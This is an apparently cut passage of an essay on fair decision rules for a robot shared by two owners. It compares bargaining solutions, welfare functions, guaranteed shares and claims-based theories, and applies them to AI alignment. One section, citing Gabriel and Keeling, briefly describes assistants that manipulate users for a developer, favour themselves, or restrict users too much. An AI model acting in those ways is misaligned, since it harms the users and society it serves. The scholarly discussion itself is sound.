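| (9, 0) | (9.5, 2.5) | (9.5, 2.5) | (9.83, 0.83) |

The baseline affects Ben's outcome more than the rule does here. Of the rules compared, the egalitarian solution is the best for him when the baseline is (0, 0) and the worst when it is (9, 0).

If Ana's old robot were good enough to give her 10, P would be the only policy that left neither owner below the baseline, so individual rationality would require P. Strictly, Nash's theory doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when both parties could gain. It can also fail to apply when one party wants only the other's failure.

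It might be reasonable for Ana to benefit from an old robot she bought with her own money, but much less so if she had taken it from Ben's shed. The theory treats these two cases alike because, as Kıbrıs explains, it counts any two negotiations with the same attainable utilities and the same disagreement point as the same problem, however else they differ. Critics have objected to this.

### Threats

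A party can also improve its position by making the other's alternative to agreement worse. Suppose Ana threatens to pour concrete over Ben's garden if they can't agree. This would be worth −50 to him and 0 to her, so the disagreement point is (0, −50). Under P the owners gain 10 and 50, with a product of 500. Under Q they gain 9 and 55, with a product of 495. No lottery gives a higher product than P, so P is now the Nash solution.

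It also satisfies strict individual rationality, because 0 is much better than −50. Every condition in Nash's theory holds, even though the robot never does anything for Ben.

Under the egalitarian solution, a threat of −10 is enough to produce P, since both owners then gain 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is harder to manipulate with threats. It still gives Ben about 4.1 under a threat of −50, and no finite threat lowers his payoff to what he gets at P, though a threat of −1000 leaves him with only about 0.4.

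Diskin and Felsenthal (2007), in *Individual rationality and bargaining*, propose a different reference point that would stop this threat. They argue that a rational party should not accept less than the minimum it would get from any Pareto-efficient agreement, or less than it could get by acting alone. Ben's worst efficient outcome is P, which gives him 0. His reference point therefore returns to 0, and the product rule gives him 5.5 again.

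Their proposal doesn't help when Ana's own alternative is worth 9, because she can get that by acting alone. It would also protect Ben less if the list of policies included an efficient one that was much worse for him than P.

Another approach is to ask whether Ana would really carry out the threat. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor does this in the post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, and criticises a rule under which each side's fallback plan is whatever maximises its own utility minus the other side's. In a game between two people who can pay each other, if one can harm the other at no loss to themselves, and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid the harm, the rule gives the first person a payment of $500. Both people therefore have a reason to invent harmful options, since they can be paid for them without using them.

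Diffractor suggests that each party's fallback should instead be its best response to the other's. If pouring the concrete would take Ana a day's work, she would have no reason to do it once the talks had failed, so the baseline would no longer include the threat. But if she doesn't care either way, every action is a best response, including pouring the concrete. Many pairs of fallback plans may also be best responses to each other, and Diffractor has no settled way to choose among them. One commenter proposes using whatever actually happens when bargaining fails, but points out that nobody can observe this if bargaining succeeds.

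The bargaining result may also depend on what the robot is currently doing. If it runs T while Ana and Ben negotiate, the status quo is (5, 3), whatever either of them threatens. In *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977) let the result depend on both the status quo and the threat point, and drop the symmetry requirement, which gives them a class of solutions but no simple formula.

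### Gauthier's baseline

The philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known attempt to remove coercion from the baseline, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that self-interested people would have reason to accept moral constraints that came from a rational bargain. But a bargain can preserve whatever coercion came before it.

Gauthier's answer was a version of the "Lockean proviso", named after John Locke's condition that people who take land must leave enough and as good for others. In Gauthier's version, nobody may better their own position through dealings that make someone else worse off. Ana has made Ben worse off if his position is worse than he could have expected without her. The parties bargain only after removing any gains that violate the proviso. For two parties, Gauthier's bargaining rule agrees with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

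Under the proviso, Ana can't use the threat of concrete, because Ben's garden would be fine without her. She also can't count an old robot she took from his shed, though she could if she had bought it fairly.

Gauthier argued that this restriction was rational as well as decent. He imagined masters who offer to stop coercing their slaves if the slaves agree to go on serving them. Both groups would gain, because the masters would no longer spend effort on coercion and the slaves would no longer suffer it. But once the coercion stops, the former slaves have no reason to keep the agreement, so a bargain that starts from coercion won't last.

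One objection is that the masters may still be able to resume the coercion. In that case the former slaves do have a reason to comply, and the masters have no selfish reason to give up their advantage. The economist James Buchanan, in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), had started from the opposite point, the distribution that would emerge from conflict without any agreed rules. If Gauthier needs the proviso to avoid that distribution, the proviso looks like one of the moral principles he had hoped to derive.

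It can also be unclear what each party would have had in the other's absence. Without Ben, Ana might have had the robot to herself, or she might not have been able to afford one. If each could have bought it alone, the baseline is (10, 9), and no policy comes close to it. If neither could, the baseline is (0, 0). Choosing between these baselines depends only on a guess about the couple's finances.

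The most serious problem for Ben is that the proviso removes only advantages gained by making someone worse off, so it does nothing for a person who has little to offer. Gauthier accepted this and said that people with severe congenital disabilities, among others, fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. If Ana could buy and run the robot without Ben, she would have no reason under this theory to share it with him, however much he needed it.

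### A baseline that ignores history

A designer could instead ignore what Ana and Ben had before and use random dictatorship as the baseline. Here that is a coin toss between P and S, which gives Ana an expected 5 and Ben 4.5. With this baseline, even ordinary individual rationality excludes P, S and T. The Nash solution from this baseline gives Ana 7.38 and Ben 6.08.

The three rules now give similar outcomes. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives about (7.33, 6.11) and the egalitarian solution gives (6.9, 6.4), so Ben's utility varies by only about a third of a point, compared with more than a point when starting from (0, 0). If a designer can justify an equal baseline, the choice among bargaining rules matters much less.

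But the baseline needs justifying. If Ana paid nine tenths of the robot's price, she could reasonably object to bargaining as though she and Ben had contributed equally. An equal baseline implies that they have equal rights to the robot, which may well be true of a couple who bought it together but doesn't follow from their preferences.

### More than two parties

Nash's product extends easily to larger groups, and Roth's theorem holds for any number of parties, but the guarantee weakens as the group grows. With $n$ parties of equal power, each is guaranteed only $1/n$ of their maximum gain. If Ana and Ben share the robot with a hundred neighbours, each person's guarantee falls from 1/2 to 1/102.

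A larger group can also split into coalitions. Suppose Ana, Ben and their neighbour Cara can divide 12 points however they like, and none of them could get anything alone. The Nash solution gives them 4 each. But if Ana and Cara could get 10 points without Ben, they would do better to leave him out than to accept 8 between them.

Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, treat such an option as a limit on the possible agreements, but still measure each person's gain from what that person would have alone. Here this means maximising the product of the three shares, provided that Ana and Cara get at least 10 in total. Ana and Cara then get 5 each, and Ben gets 2. If Ana and Cara could instead count their 10 points as their baseline, 5 each, the three would divide only the remaining 2 points, and Ben would get 2/3.

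The *Shapley value* also gives Ben 2/3 of a point. It gives each person the average amount they add to the total when the three join the group in a random order. Ben adds 2 points if he joins last, which happens a third of the time, and nothing otherwise.

If Ana and Cara could get all 12 points without Ben, he would get nothing under any of these methods. That outcome is efficient, and no person or coalition could do better by leaving. Individual rationality protected Ben when Ana needed his consent, but here she and Cara can go ahead without it.

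The calculation also assumes that we know what each coalition could get, and Diffractor points out that this depends on what everybody else does. Ana and Cara might get 10 points if Ben accepts being left out, and far fewer if he blocks the drive or buys a robot with the people across the road. One way to set the figure is to imagine each coalition fighting everyone outside it, but then the coalition with the most damaging threat does best. Diffractor's alternative, in which coalitions fall back on best responses, leaves open whether the outsiders act together or separately.

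## Welfare functions and fair shares

Bargaining protects Ben only to the extent that he has something to withhold, so it stops protecting him once Ana and Cara can manage without him. A designer who chooses for the whole household can instead use a *welfare function*, a formula that combines everyone's utilities into one number, and have the robot run the policy that scores highest. Ben's utility then counts even if he could not stop the others from going ahead. Whether the robot still runs P depends on the formula, and often on how each person's utility is scaled.

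### Adding up utilities

The simplest welfare function is the plain sum. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes it as the most commonly accepted method in fields from philosophy to AI development, and one that seems obvious and theory-neutral. For the five policies in the original table, Q has the highest total. But Ben's preferences don't determine the size of his numbers:

| Ben's utilities | P | Q | R | S | T | Highest total |
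|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 5.3 | P |
| As in the original table | 10 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 8 | Q |
| Doubled | 10 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 11 | R |
| Multiplied by 10 | 10 | 59 | 76 | 90 | 35 | S |

All four rows describe the same man with the same preferences. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) raise this objection in *Policy Aggregation* to building a shared AI system by adding up people's reward functions, which score each action from one person's point of view. A machine can work out a reward function from somebody's behavior, but a person whose rewards all doubled would behave in exactly the same way, so the designer can't learn which row is right by watching Ben.

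As with the weights earlier, P has the highest sum whenever one of Ben's points counts for less than a fifth of one of Ana's. The sum can therefore rule out neglect only after somebody has decided how their points compare.

### Finding a common scale

*Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) lists four ways to compare one person's welfare with another's, including the following three. Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that the smallest difference a person can notice should count the same for everyone. Happiness researchers take people's survey answers as measurements. Harsanyi asked people to imagine not knowing who they would be, and to compare being one person in one situation with being another person in a different one. He assumed they would all reach the same answers. Critics dispute that assumption and doubt that one person's perceptions are comparable with another's.

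The remaining proposal is the *zero-one rule*, which gives everyone's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. It needs no information beyond each party's preferences. Under this rule Q scores about 1.46 and R about 1.38, while P and S score 1 each. *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal, 2000) derives a similar rule, which divides each person's utility by the most they could get.

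With two parties, the zero-one sum can never make P the sole winner. P gives Ana 1 and Ben 0, for a total of 1, while Ben's favourite policy gives him 1 and Ana at least 0, so it always scores at least as much. A larger group's preferences can still outweigh Ben's. If six people had Ana's preferences and Ben were alone in his, P would score 6 and Q about 5.96.

People have long disputed what the rule claims. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that it would treat a small gamble over a dollar as equally important to a rich person and a poor one. Its defenders, Fleurbaey and Zuber report, often answer that they are proposing a fair way to count people's preferences, not claiming that people enjoy their best options equally. The philosopher Daniel Hausman went further in 1995, arguing that if well-being is only the satisfaction of preferences, then two people at the bottom of their rankings are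 equally badly off and two people at the top are equally well off, so no other rule is possible. He found the results implausible and blamed that theory of well-being.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares six methods of rescaling utilities so that some statistic is the same for everyone, and denies that the zero-one rule is the only candidate. The table applies the six methods to Ana and Ben, counting each policy once. The last column adds the concrete from Ana's earlier threat as a sixth policy, worth (0, −50).

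| What the method makes equal | One of Ben's points, in Ana's points | With the concrete added |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best (the zero-one rule) | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| Distance from worst to average | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| Distance from average to best | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Variance (average squared distance from the average) | 1.13 | 0.19 |
| Average distance from the median | 1.08 | 0.29 |
| Average distance between two policies | 1.09 | 0.25 |

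For the original policies, all six methods lead to Q, because they all value one of Ben's points at between 0.2 and 1.5 of Ana's, and Q has the highest total throughout that range. Adding the concrete lowers that value below 0.2 under three of the methods, so the robot runs P under those three. Neither owner wants the concrete and the robot won't pour it, but including it as an option stretches Ben's scale so far that the difference between P and Q looks trivial. Arrow had already complained that adding an option can change a zero-one ranking in this way.

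In the comparison of the six methods, equalising variance comes out as the best way to give everyone an "equal say". The version used there gives more weight to options that the chooser was more likely to face. If the concrete has a weight of 1 per cent, equalising the variance makes one of Ben's points worth 0.57 of one of Ana's, and the robot runs Q again. The zero-one rule still gives 0.17, because it depends only on the extremes.

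The paper also recommends setting each scale across all the decisions somebody might face, so that a choice can matter more to one party than to another. This makes it harder to distort the result by adding one very bad option, but it may not help Ben. Suppose the choice of policy covers a fifth of the distance between Ana's worst and best possible lives, but only a fiftieth of the distance for Ben. A zero-one sum over whole lives then selects P. Someone who trusts that comparison should accept the result, because the comparison implies that Ben's loss is small.

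Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a different common scale, on which a little more money is worth the same to everybody at the poverty line. If people are averse to risk, a little more money is then worth more to anyone below the line than to anyone above it. A designer could do the same with hours of the robot's time. Under P, Ana has the whole day and Ben has no hours, which puts him below any line the designer might draw. Giving him a few minutes would raise the total, so P could not be the best policy. But the designer would need a resource that both owners value, and a reason for drawing the line at, say, two hours rather than four.

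### The worst-off party

*Maximin* ranks policies by the utility of whoever does worst. The lowest utility is 0 under P and S, 3 under T, 5 under Q and 6 under R, so the robot runs R. If the robot can use lotteries, the egalitarian solution's mixture of Q and R is slightly better, because it gives both owners 6.6.

Maximin doesn't always penalize waste. Suppose the robot could do everything it does in R but leave Ben's tools out in the rain, for utilities of (6, 6.5). The lowest utility is still 6, so maximin ranks this policy level with R. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the utility of the second-worst-off party, then the third, and so on, so it selects R. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) note in *Fair Public Decision Making* that leximin's choices are always Pareto-efficient.

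On the table's scales, both rules exclude P by a wide margin. But like the egalitarian solution, they depend on the scales, and in the opposite direction from a sum. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 makes a sum select S, but maximin with lotteries then leaves him with only 0.98 on his original scale. If we divide his utilities by 10 instead, maximin with lotteries leaves Ana with almost nothing, about 0.87, because the robot gives up nearly all her utility for tiny increases in his.

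Maximin also depends on where each scale starts. Adding a constant to all of Ben's utilities never changes which policy has the highest sum. But if we add 10 or more, Ana is worst off under every policy, so maximin selects P, the best policy for her. This may be the right result if Ben has a comfortable life and the workshop is all Ana has. Maximin protects whoever is worst off, who may not be the person whose wishes the robot ignores.

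### Giving priority to the worse off

A *prioritarian* welfare function is a compromise between the sum and maximin. It counts everybody's gains, but a gain of a given size counts for more when it goes to someone with less. In symbols, it maximises

$$f(u_1) + f(u_2),$$

where $f$ is an increasing curve that gets flatter as utility rises.

Whether this excludes P depends on how steep the curve is near zero utility. Suppose the robot runs P, and the designer introduces a small chance $t$ of running Q instead. Ana expects to lose $t$ points and Ben expects to gain $5t$. Ana's loss lowers the score by about $f'(10)$ times $t$, where $f'$ is the slope of the curve. If the slope grows without bound as utility approaches zero, then for a small enough $t$ Ben's gain outweighs her loss, however we scale his utilities. So P can't be the best choice, and the best choice gives everyone more than zero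 if some option does.

A curve with a finite slope at zero does not guarantee this. With $f(u) = \log(1+u)$, the robot runs P once one of Ben's points is worth less than 1/55 of Ana's. This is better for Ben than the plain sum, where the threshold was 1/5, but he still gets nothing if his scale is small enough.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses a family of welfare functions called *isoelastic* to choose one AI policy for several parties. In the standard formula,

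$$f(u) = \frac{u^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

with $f(u) = \log u$ when $\alpha = 1$. The number $\alpha$ sets how much priority the worse off receive.

| $\alpha$ | Equivalent to | Utilities (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The plain sum | (9, 5) |
| 1 | The Nash product, measured from (0, 0) | (8.25, 5.5) |
| 2 | – | (7.42, 6.06) |
| Rising without limit | Maximin | (6.6, 6.6) |

Every $\alpha$ above zero makes the slope infinite at the bottom of the scale, so every row except the first guarantees Ben something, though possibly very little. If $\alpha$ is 1/2 and we divide Ben's utilities by a thousand, he gets about 0.25 on his original scale. The guarantee also only keeps him above the bottom of the scale. If the designer puts the bottom at −50, where the concrete would leave him, P is already 50 points above it, and the guarantee no longer excludes P.

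The argument assumes that the designer applies the curve to each owner's *expected* utility. Many prioritarians would instead apply it to the utility each person ends up with and then take the average. A lottery can then never score higher than the best policy in it, so a small chance of Q no longer helps. With a square-root curve, a coin toss between P and S scores about 3.08 and T scores about 3.97, so the robot would prefer T, even though the toss gives Ana the same expected utility as T and Ben 1.5 points more.

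Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge that prioritarian criteria can conflict with people's unanimous preferences over lotteries. A good reason to accept this conflict is that one owner will have nothing once the coin has landed. But if P, S and T were the only policies, the robot would choose T over a lottery that is better for Ben and no worse for Ana.

In *Relative Priority*, Buchak favours the worse off for a different reason. She thinks their good matters more because they are worse off than others, not because their well-being is low in absolute terms. A simple formula in this spirit gives a fixed share of the weight, say 60 per cent, to whoever has less. On the table's scales, this is more than enough to exclude P. But if we divide Ben's utilities by 10, P scores 4 and Q scores 3.9. As with any other fixed weight in a sum, rescaling one person's utilities can change which option wins.

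### Swapping the names

All the welfare functions above treat the owners alike in one respect, known as *anonymity*. Swapping the owners' names doesn't change the evaluation, so a score of 10 for Ana and 0 for Ben counts as much as 0 for Ana and 10 for Ben.

A choice rule is anonymous if the robot would do the same thing after the owners exchanged preferences. The rule "Run Ana's favourite" is not anonymous. If Ana were the gardener and Ben the furniture restorer, the robot would switch from P to S, even though it would still be serving one gardener and one restorer. Anonymity therefore excludes any rule that makes one owner a dictator.

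Anonymity doesn't exclude the outcome P. If Ben's utilities are a tenth of those in the table, the plain sum selects P, and it would still select P if he and Ana swapped preferences. Anonymity guarantees Ben that the robot would have served him as well as it serves Ana if he had wanted what she wants, but this may be of little use to him because he wants to grow vegetables.

A robot that runs P regardless of what either owner wants is also anonymous, because it ignores both equally. Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin (2021), in *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining*, combine anonymity with *neutrality*, the equal treatment of the options, which rules out a built-in preference for workshops. But the plain sum is anonymous, neutral and efficient, and still selects P on some scales.

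### Guaranteed shares

A designer can guarantee each party a minimum instead of scoring outcomes. One way is random dictatorship, the coin toss used earlier as a baseline for bargaining. It is anonymous and requires knowing only each owner's favourite policy, but it is wasteful, because both owners would be better off with R than with the coin toss. If the designer tosses the coin only once, the robot may run P permanently, even though Ben had the same chance as Ana of getting his way.

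Bogomolnaia and colleagues study the best guarantees that a procedure can offer when each party knows nothing about the others and assumes that they will be as obstructive as possible. For two people, the best guarantees turn out to be symmetrical. A chance of getting somebody's best option must come with an equal chance of their worst, and likewise for the second-best and second-worst. The symmetry still leaves a choice between procedures:

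| Procedure | Ana's guarantee | Ben's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin to choose a dictator | 5 | 4.5 |
| Choose among the five policies at random | 6 | 4.8 |
| Let each owner veto two policies | 6 | 5 |
| Let each owner veto one policy, then toss a coin to choose a dictator | 7 | 5 |

Vetoes work well for Ben. If each owner has two, Ben strikes out P and T, Ana strikes out S and T, and the robot must run Q or R. The owners only have to report rankings, so nobody has to compare their utilities.

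But the effect of vetoes depends on how we count the options. Suppose Ana lists five versions of P that differ only in the colour of the robot's apron. There are now nine policies, so Ana and Ben get four vetoes each. Ben can strike out only four of the five versions, and Ana can use her vetoes on Q, R, S and T, which leaves one version of P.

Alamdari and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring the volume of sets of policies instead of counting policies. They represent each policy by how often the machine would take each action in each situation, so the set of all policies forms a shape with a volume. They then use the *proportional veto core*, which gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. With two owners, each can block a policy if they prefer more than half of the total volume to it. Near-copies add almost nothing to the volume, so Ana gains little by listing them.

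Vetoes also become scarce in large groups. If there are at least as many people as options, the best guarantee Bogomolnaia and colleagues can offer everyone is the right to demand a random choice among all the options. With a hundred neighbours and five policies, that right would be worth 4.8 to Ben.

A *proportional share* sets the minimum directly. Conitzer and colleagues define it as $1/n$ of the utility a party would get as dictator, where $n$ is the number of parties. Ana's share is 5 and Ben's is 4.5. Q and R meet both minimums, while P, S and T each give someone less than their share. Changing the units of Ben's utilities doesn't affect which outcomes pass, but changing their zero point can. If we counted his utilities from −50, P would give him 50 out of a possible 59 and would easily pass.

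The owners can always get proportional shares if they accept a lottery, since random dictatorship provides them. Without a lottery, proportional shares may be impossible. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) gives the case of two people and two outcomes, each of which benefits only one of them. If P and S were the robot's only policies, one owner would get nothing.

Conitzer and colleagues try to solve this problem by considering several decisions together. In their example, Alice likes Italian food and Bob likes Indian, but he may agree to an Italian dinner if he chooses the film afterwards. Similarly, Ana and Ben could run P one week and S the next. Ana would then get a total of 10 and Ben 9, which are exactly their proportional shares for the two weeks.

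Taking turns can still be inefficient, because two weeks of R would give them 12 and 14. It also doesn't guarantee everyone a full proportional share when some decisions matter more than others. The paper therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that each party would reach their proportional share if they could change one decision in their favour. Maximising the product of utilities always meets this requirement and is always efficient. But when there is only one decision, every outcome meets the requirement, including P, because Ben could change P to S.

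### Why envy is a poor test here

The best-known test of a fair division is *envy-freeness*, which requires that nobody prefer somebody else's share to their own. It works well for dividing a pile of tools. If Ana takes all of them, Ben prefers her share to his, so the division fails the test, and we can tell this without comparing their utilities.

The envy test doesn't work for one decision that applies to everyone. Conitzer and colleagues point out that if Alice envied Bob at the Italian restaurant and changed places with him, she would be at the other end of the table eating the same food. Similarly, Ana and Ben both live with P. There is no separate share for Ben to envy, so every policy passes the test, including P.

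The designer could treat the robot's day as a set of hours to divide between the owners. Ben would then envy Ana under P, because he would like her hours for his garden. But the policies that seem fairest may also fail this version of the test. Under Q, Ana has the days and Ben has the evenings, and he would presumably prefer the days. Under R, Ben has the better part of the day, and Ana might well want to swap. Alternating whole days between workshop and garden would remove the envy, but if each owner values this arrangement at the average of P and S, both would be better off with R.

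### When fairness costs efficiency

R is both efficient and reasonably fair, so Ana and Ben don't have to choose between efficiency and fairness, but other groups sometimes do. In *Rawlsian equity*, Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez (2026) study how to give one object each to several people when nobody has a prior claim and only their rankings are known. They consider a complaint justified when somebody prefers another person's object to their own and ranks it lower than its holder does. This is meant to favour the person for whom the object is a less attractive fallback. A fixed order decides between people who rank the object equally.

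Their example of a conflict needs only three people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are moving into a house with an attic, a balcony room and a cellar. All three rank the cellar last. Ana and Ben prefer the attic to the balcony room, while Cara prefers the balcony room to the attic. Ties go to Ana, then Ben, then Cara.

The only allocation that leaves nobody with a justified complaint gives Ana the balcony room, Ben the cellar and Cara the attic. Yet if Ana and Cara swapped rooms, both would have their first choice and Ben would still have the cellar.

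The swap fails the fairness test because it gives Ben a justified complaint, even though he would be in the cellar with or without it. He would like the balcony room, which is his second choice. While Ana has it, their claims are equal and the tie goes to her. Once Cara has it, Ben's claim is stronger than hers, because the room is her first choice.

Ekici and colleagues show that a weaker requirement removes the conflict. Their procedure first finds the fair allocation and makes the assignment final for anyone whose object nobody else wants, so here Ben stays in the cellar. It then repeats this for the others, and Ana and Cara get their favourite rooms. The result is always efficient. Whenever it differs from the original fair allocation, some people are better off and nobody is worse off.

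Concern for the worst-off person doesn't by itself require the inefficient allocation. Somebody must have the cellar, so applying leximin to the ranks people receive would give the other two their first choices. The conflict comes from judging complaints between two people at a time, without asking whether upholding them would help anybody. That method does let Ben check whether he has a complaint by looking at just one other person's room, while under leximin he would have to compare whole allocations.

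People can also gain under the pairwise test by lying about what they want. If all three ranked the attic first, the balcony room second and the cellar last, Ben would get the balcony room. If he pretended to prefer the balcony room to the attic, he would strengthen his claim to the attic and get it instead. Ekici and colleagues prove that no rule satisfying their fairness test can always prevent such lies.

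## Whose wishes have a claim, and when they may be set aside

Under Ekici and colleagues' test, not every disappointment is a justified complaint. The idea of a degenerate outcome is less discriminating, because any disregard for a party's wishes counts as a fault, whatever those wishes are.

Not everyone's wishes have a claim on the robot. If Cara next door would like it to paint Ana's front door green, the robot can ignore her, just as it can ignore a burglar who wants it to open the door. Even among the people the robot serves, wanting something strongly doesn't necessarily give someone a strong claim to it. In 1975 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denied that this preference makes the man's claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat. Similarly, if Ben longs for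 prize marrows and Ana needs to earn a living, we can't tell from their utilities alone what the robot owes either of them.

### Claims in proportion to their strength

In the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, a person has a claim to a good if other people owe it to them, not merely if it would be useful to them. Ben might have a claim on the robot because he paid for half of it, because Ana promised him the evenings, or because he needs the food he grows. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

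If Ana and Ben have equal claims, P is unfair because it satisfies hers completely and his not at all. If we measure each owner's satisfaction as a fraction of the most they could get, the fairest efficient choice is the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery, which gives both owners the same fraction.

But fairness in this sense doesn't require anybody to get anything. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that equal amounts achieve perfect fairness even if everyone gets nothing. A robot that never left its box would therefore be perfectly fair to two owners with equal claims, and any reason to unpack it would have to be something other than fairness, such as efficiency. *Fairness between competing claims* rejects this part of the theory and argues that fairness depends on more than how well one claim fares relative to another. On that view, Ben could call the boxed robot unfair because he was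 owed some work, even though Ana got none either.

Unequal claims cause a different problem. When people compete for something indivisible, such as a kidney, Broome recommends a lottery in which each person's chance matches the strength of their claim. Suppose Ana paid nine tenths of the robot's price and nothing else gives either owner a claim. A nine-to-one lottery between P and S is worth 9 to Ana and 0.9 to Ben. Q also gives Ana 9, but it gives Ben 5. Strict proportionality still counts Q as less fair than the lottery, because Q gives Ana 90 per cent of the most she could get and Ben 56 per cent of the most he could get, which is far from nine to one. Broome allows other considerations to outweigh fairness, and here they surely should.

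The efficient choice that matches a nine-to-one division is roughly an 80 per cent chance of P and a 20 per cent chance of Q. P is therefore unfair if Ben has any claim, but if his claim is weak, he is missing only a small chance of something better. Critics doubt that anyone can calculate the strength of claims in most cases. Ana's nine tenths is precise only because she kept the receipt, and a promise or a need would be much harder to put a number on.

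*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on AI alignment, defends Broome's proportional rule for machines and concludes that their decisions should include some randomness. Its reasons are that AI systems operate at large scale and that many organisations come to rely on the same algorithm. For example, if every employer in a town ranks applicants with the same program, the person it always places second may never get a job. A weighted lottery would give that person a chance each time.

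### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

In Scanlon's later theory, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong, roughly, if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. To decide whether Ben could reasonably reject a principle, we compare the burden it would place on somebody in his position with the burdens the alternatives would place on other people.

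The principle behind P might be that a shared machine serves whoever sets it up first. Ben can object that this leaves him with nothing. Ana's only objection to a principle that leads to Q is that she would lose the robot in the evenings, when she has little for it to do. Ben's objection is much stronger, so he can reasonably reject the principle behind P.

Choosing between Q and R is harder. Under Q, Ben falls 4 points short of his best policy, and under R, Ana falls 4 points short of hers. Scanlon would compare people's reasons for wanting things, not their points. If Ana's income depends on the workshop and Ben gardens for pleasure, her objection to R may be stronger than his objection to Q. If the garden feeds them both, her objection may be weaker.

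Scanlon also compares objections one person at a time. In his example, a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers would miss part of the match, because none of them has an objection as serious as his. The same reasoning would protect Ben if he lived with six people who all wanted what Ana wants. A zero-one sum selects P for that household, but each of the six would lose only a tenth of their range under Q, and Scanlon doesn't allow those losses to be added together to outweigh Ben's.

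The theory restricts what can count against Ben when we ask whether he can reasonably reject P. Ana can appeal to her own losses, but not to the household's total utility. This restriction is a reply to the common criticism that the theory's verdicts depend entirely on the word "reasonably", so it seems to add nothing if we already know that P is unfair to Ben.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

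In *A Matter of Principle*, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling apply this way of thinking to AI alignment. They criticise the proposals that AI should follow human intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that these standards give too little guidance to a system that deals with many parties, and neglect the need to justify its operation to the people it affects. They propose instead to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process and that people with different values could accept as justified.

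On this account, Ben's main objection to P is that nobody has justified the principle behind it to him. He could make the same objection if the manufacturer installed Q without asking anyone, although he would have less reason to. P could also be acceptable if Ana and Ben had agreed through a fair process that paid work comes first, and there was always enough of it to fill the day, because the robot would then be following a principle they both helped choose.

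Gabriel and Keeling also wrote a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that describes alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it *disproportionately* favours:

- itself at the expense of the user or society
- the user at the expense of society
- the developer at the expense of the user or society
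- society at the expense of the user.

For example, an assistant might manipulate its user to serve the developer's goals, help a user dominate other people, or restrict the user too much for the sake of national security. The chapter also includes failures that harm the user or society and benefit nobody, such as a breakdown.

On this list, T resembles a breakdown, since both owners lose and nobody gains. P is favouritism, because the robot serves Ana at Ben's expense. Ben is also a user, but the chapter counts both users and non-users as part of society, so the robot still favours one user over part of society.

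The list doesn't include favouring the user at the expense of the developer. A system with strong privacy protections might please users but deprive its developer of data it wants to sell. Gabriel and Keeling think such a system could be value-aligned but commercially unviable. So even on an account that treats neglect as a form of misalignment, a system can sometimes deny a party what it wants without being misaligned.

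The main difficulty is deciding what counts as favouring a user "disproportionately". An assistant that couldn't favour its user at all would be useless, and Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be loyal, but not too loyal. For them, what is proportionate depends on principles that society chooses through a fair process, including principles about rights, and not on weighing one party's utility against another's. The designer therefore can't tell from the table alone whether P favours Ana disproportionately.

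### Finding a fair process

One candidate for a fair process is the *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants. People behind the veil chose principles that prioritized the worst-off more often than people who knew their position, and they were more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. The difference came from greater concern for fairness, not from political views or attitudes to risk.

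If Ana and Ben didn't know which of them would be the gardener, they probably wouldn't choose a principle that led to P. That is some evidence that the principle is unfair. But somebody still has to decide who goes behind the veil, and whether they should forget only their positions or also their moral convictions.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* why a political process might be needed. People don't know which moral theory is right, or even how to act while they are unsure, so experts can't fully justify their choice of principles on theoretical grounds. A democratic procedure might justify it politically instead. But alignment can itself become illegitimate coercion. If a hundred neighbours outvote Ben, he still has to live with a robot that works against him. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment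 with public participation, along with safeguards against anyone monopolising AI.

Another approach focuses less on who trains a machine than on whether people can challenge its decisions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* compares AI systems with unelected officials. The public has good reason to accept controversial decisions from such officials if democratic institutions oversee their work and they can give justifications that people can contest. Ben could use such an arrangement to challenge the robot's decisions, whether or not he helped set the robot up.

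It would be easier for a robot to predict Ben's objections than to hear them from him. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished solitary reasoning from justification addressed to the people affected, who can reply. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a "soft" version of his approach, in which a system models the counterarguments that affected people would make. It also cites research finding that language models' simulations still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. If the robot predicts Ben's objections poorly, it may wrongly conclude that he has no valid claim.

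### Agreed standards instead of combined preferences

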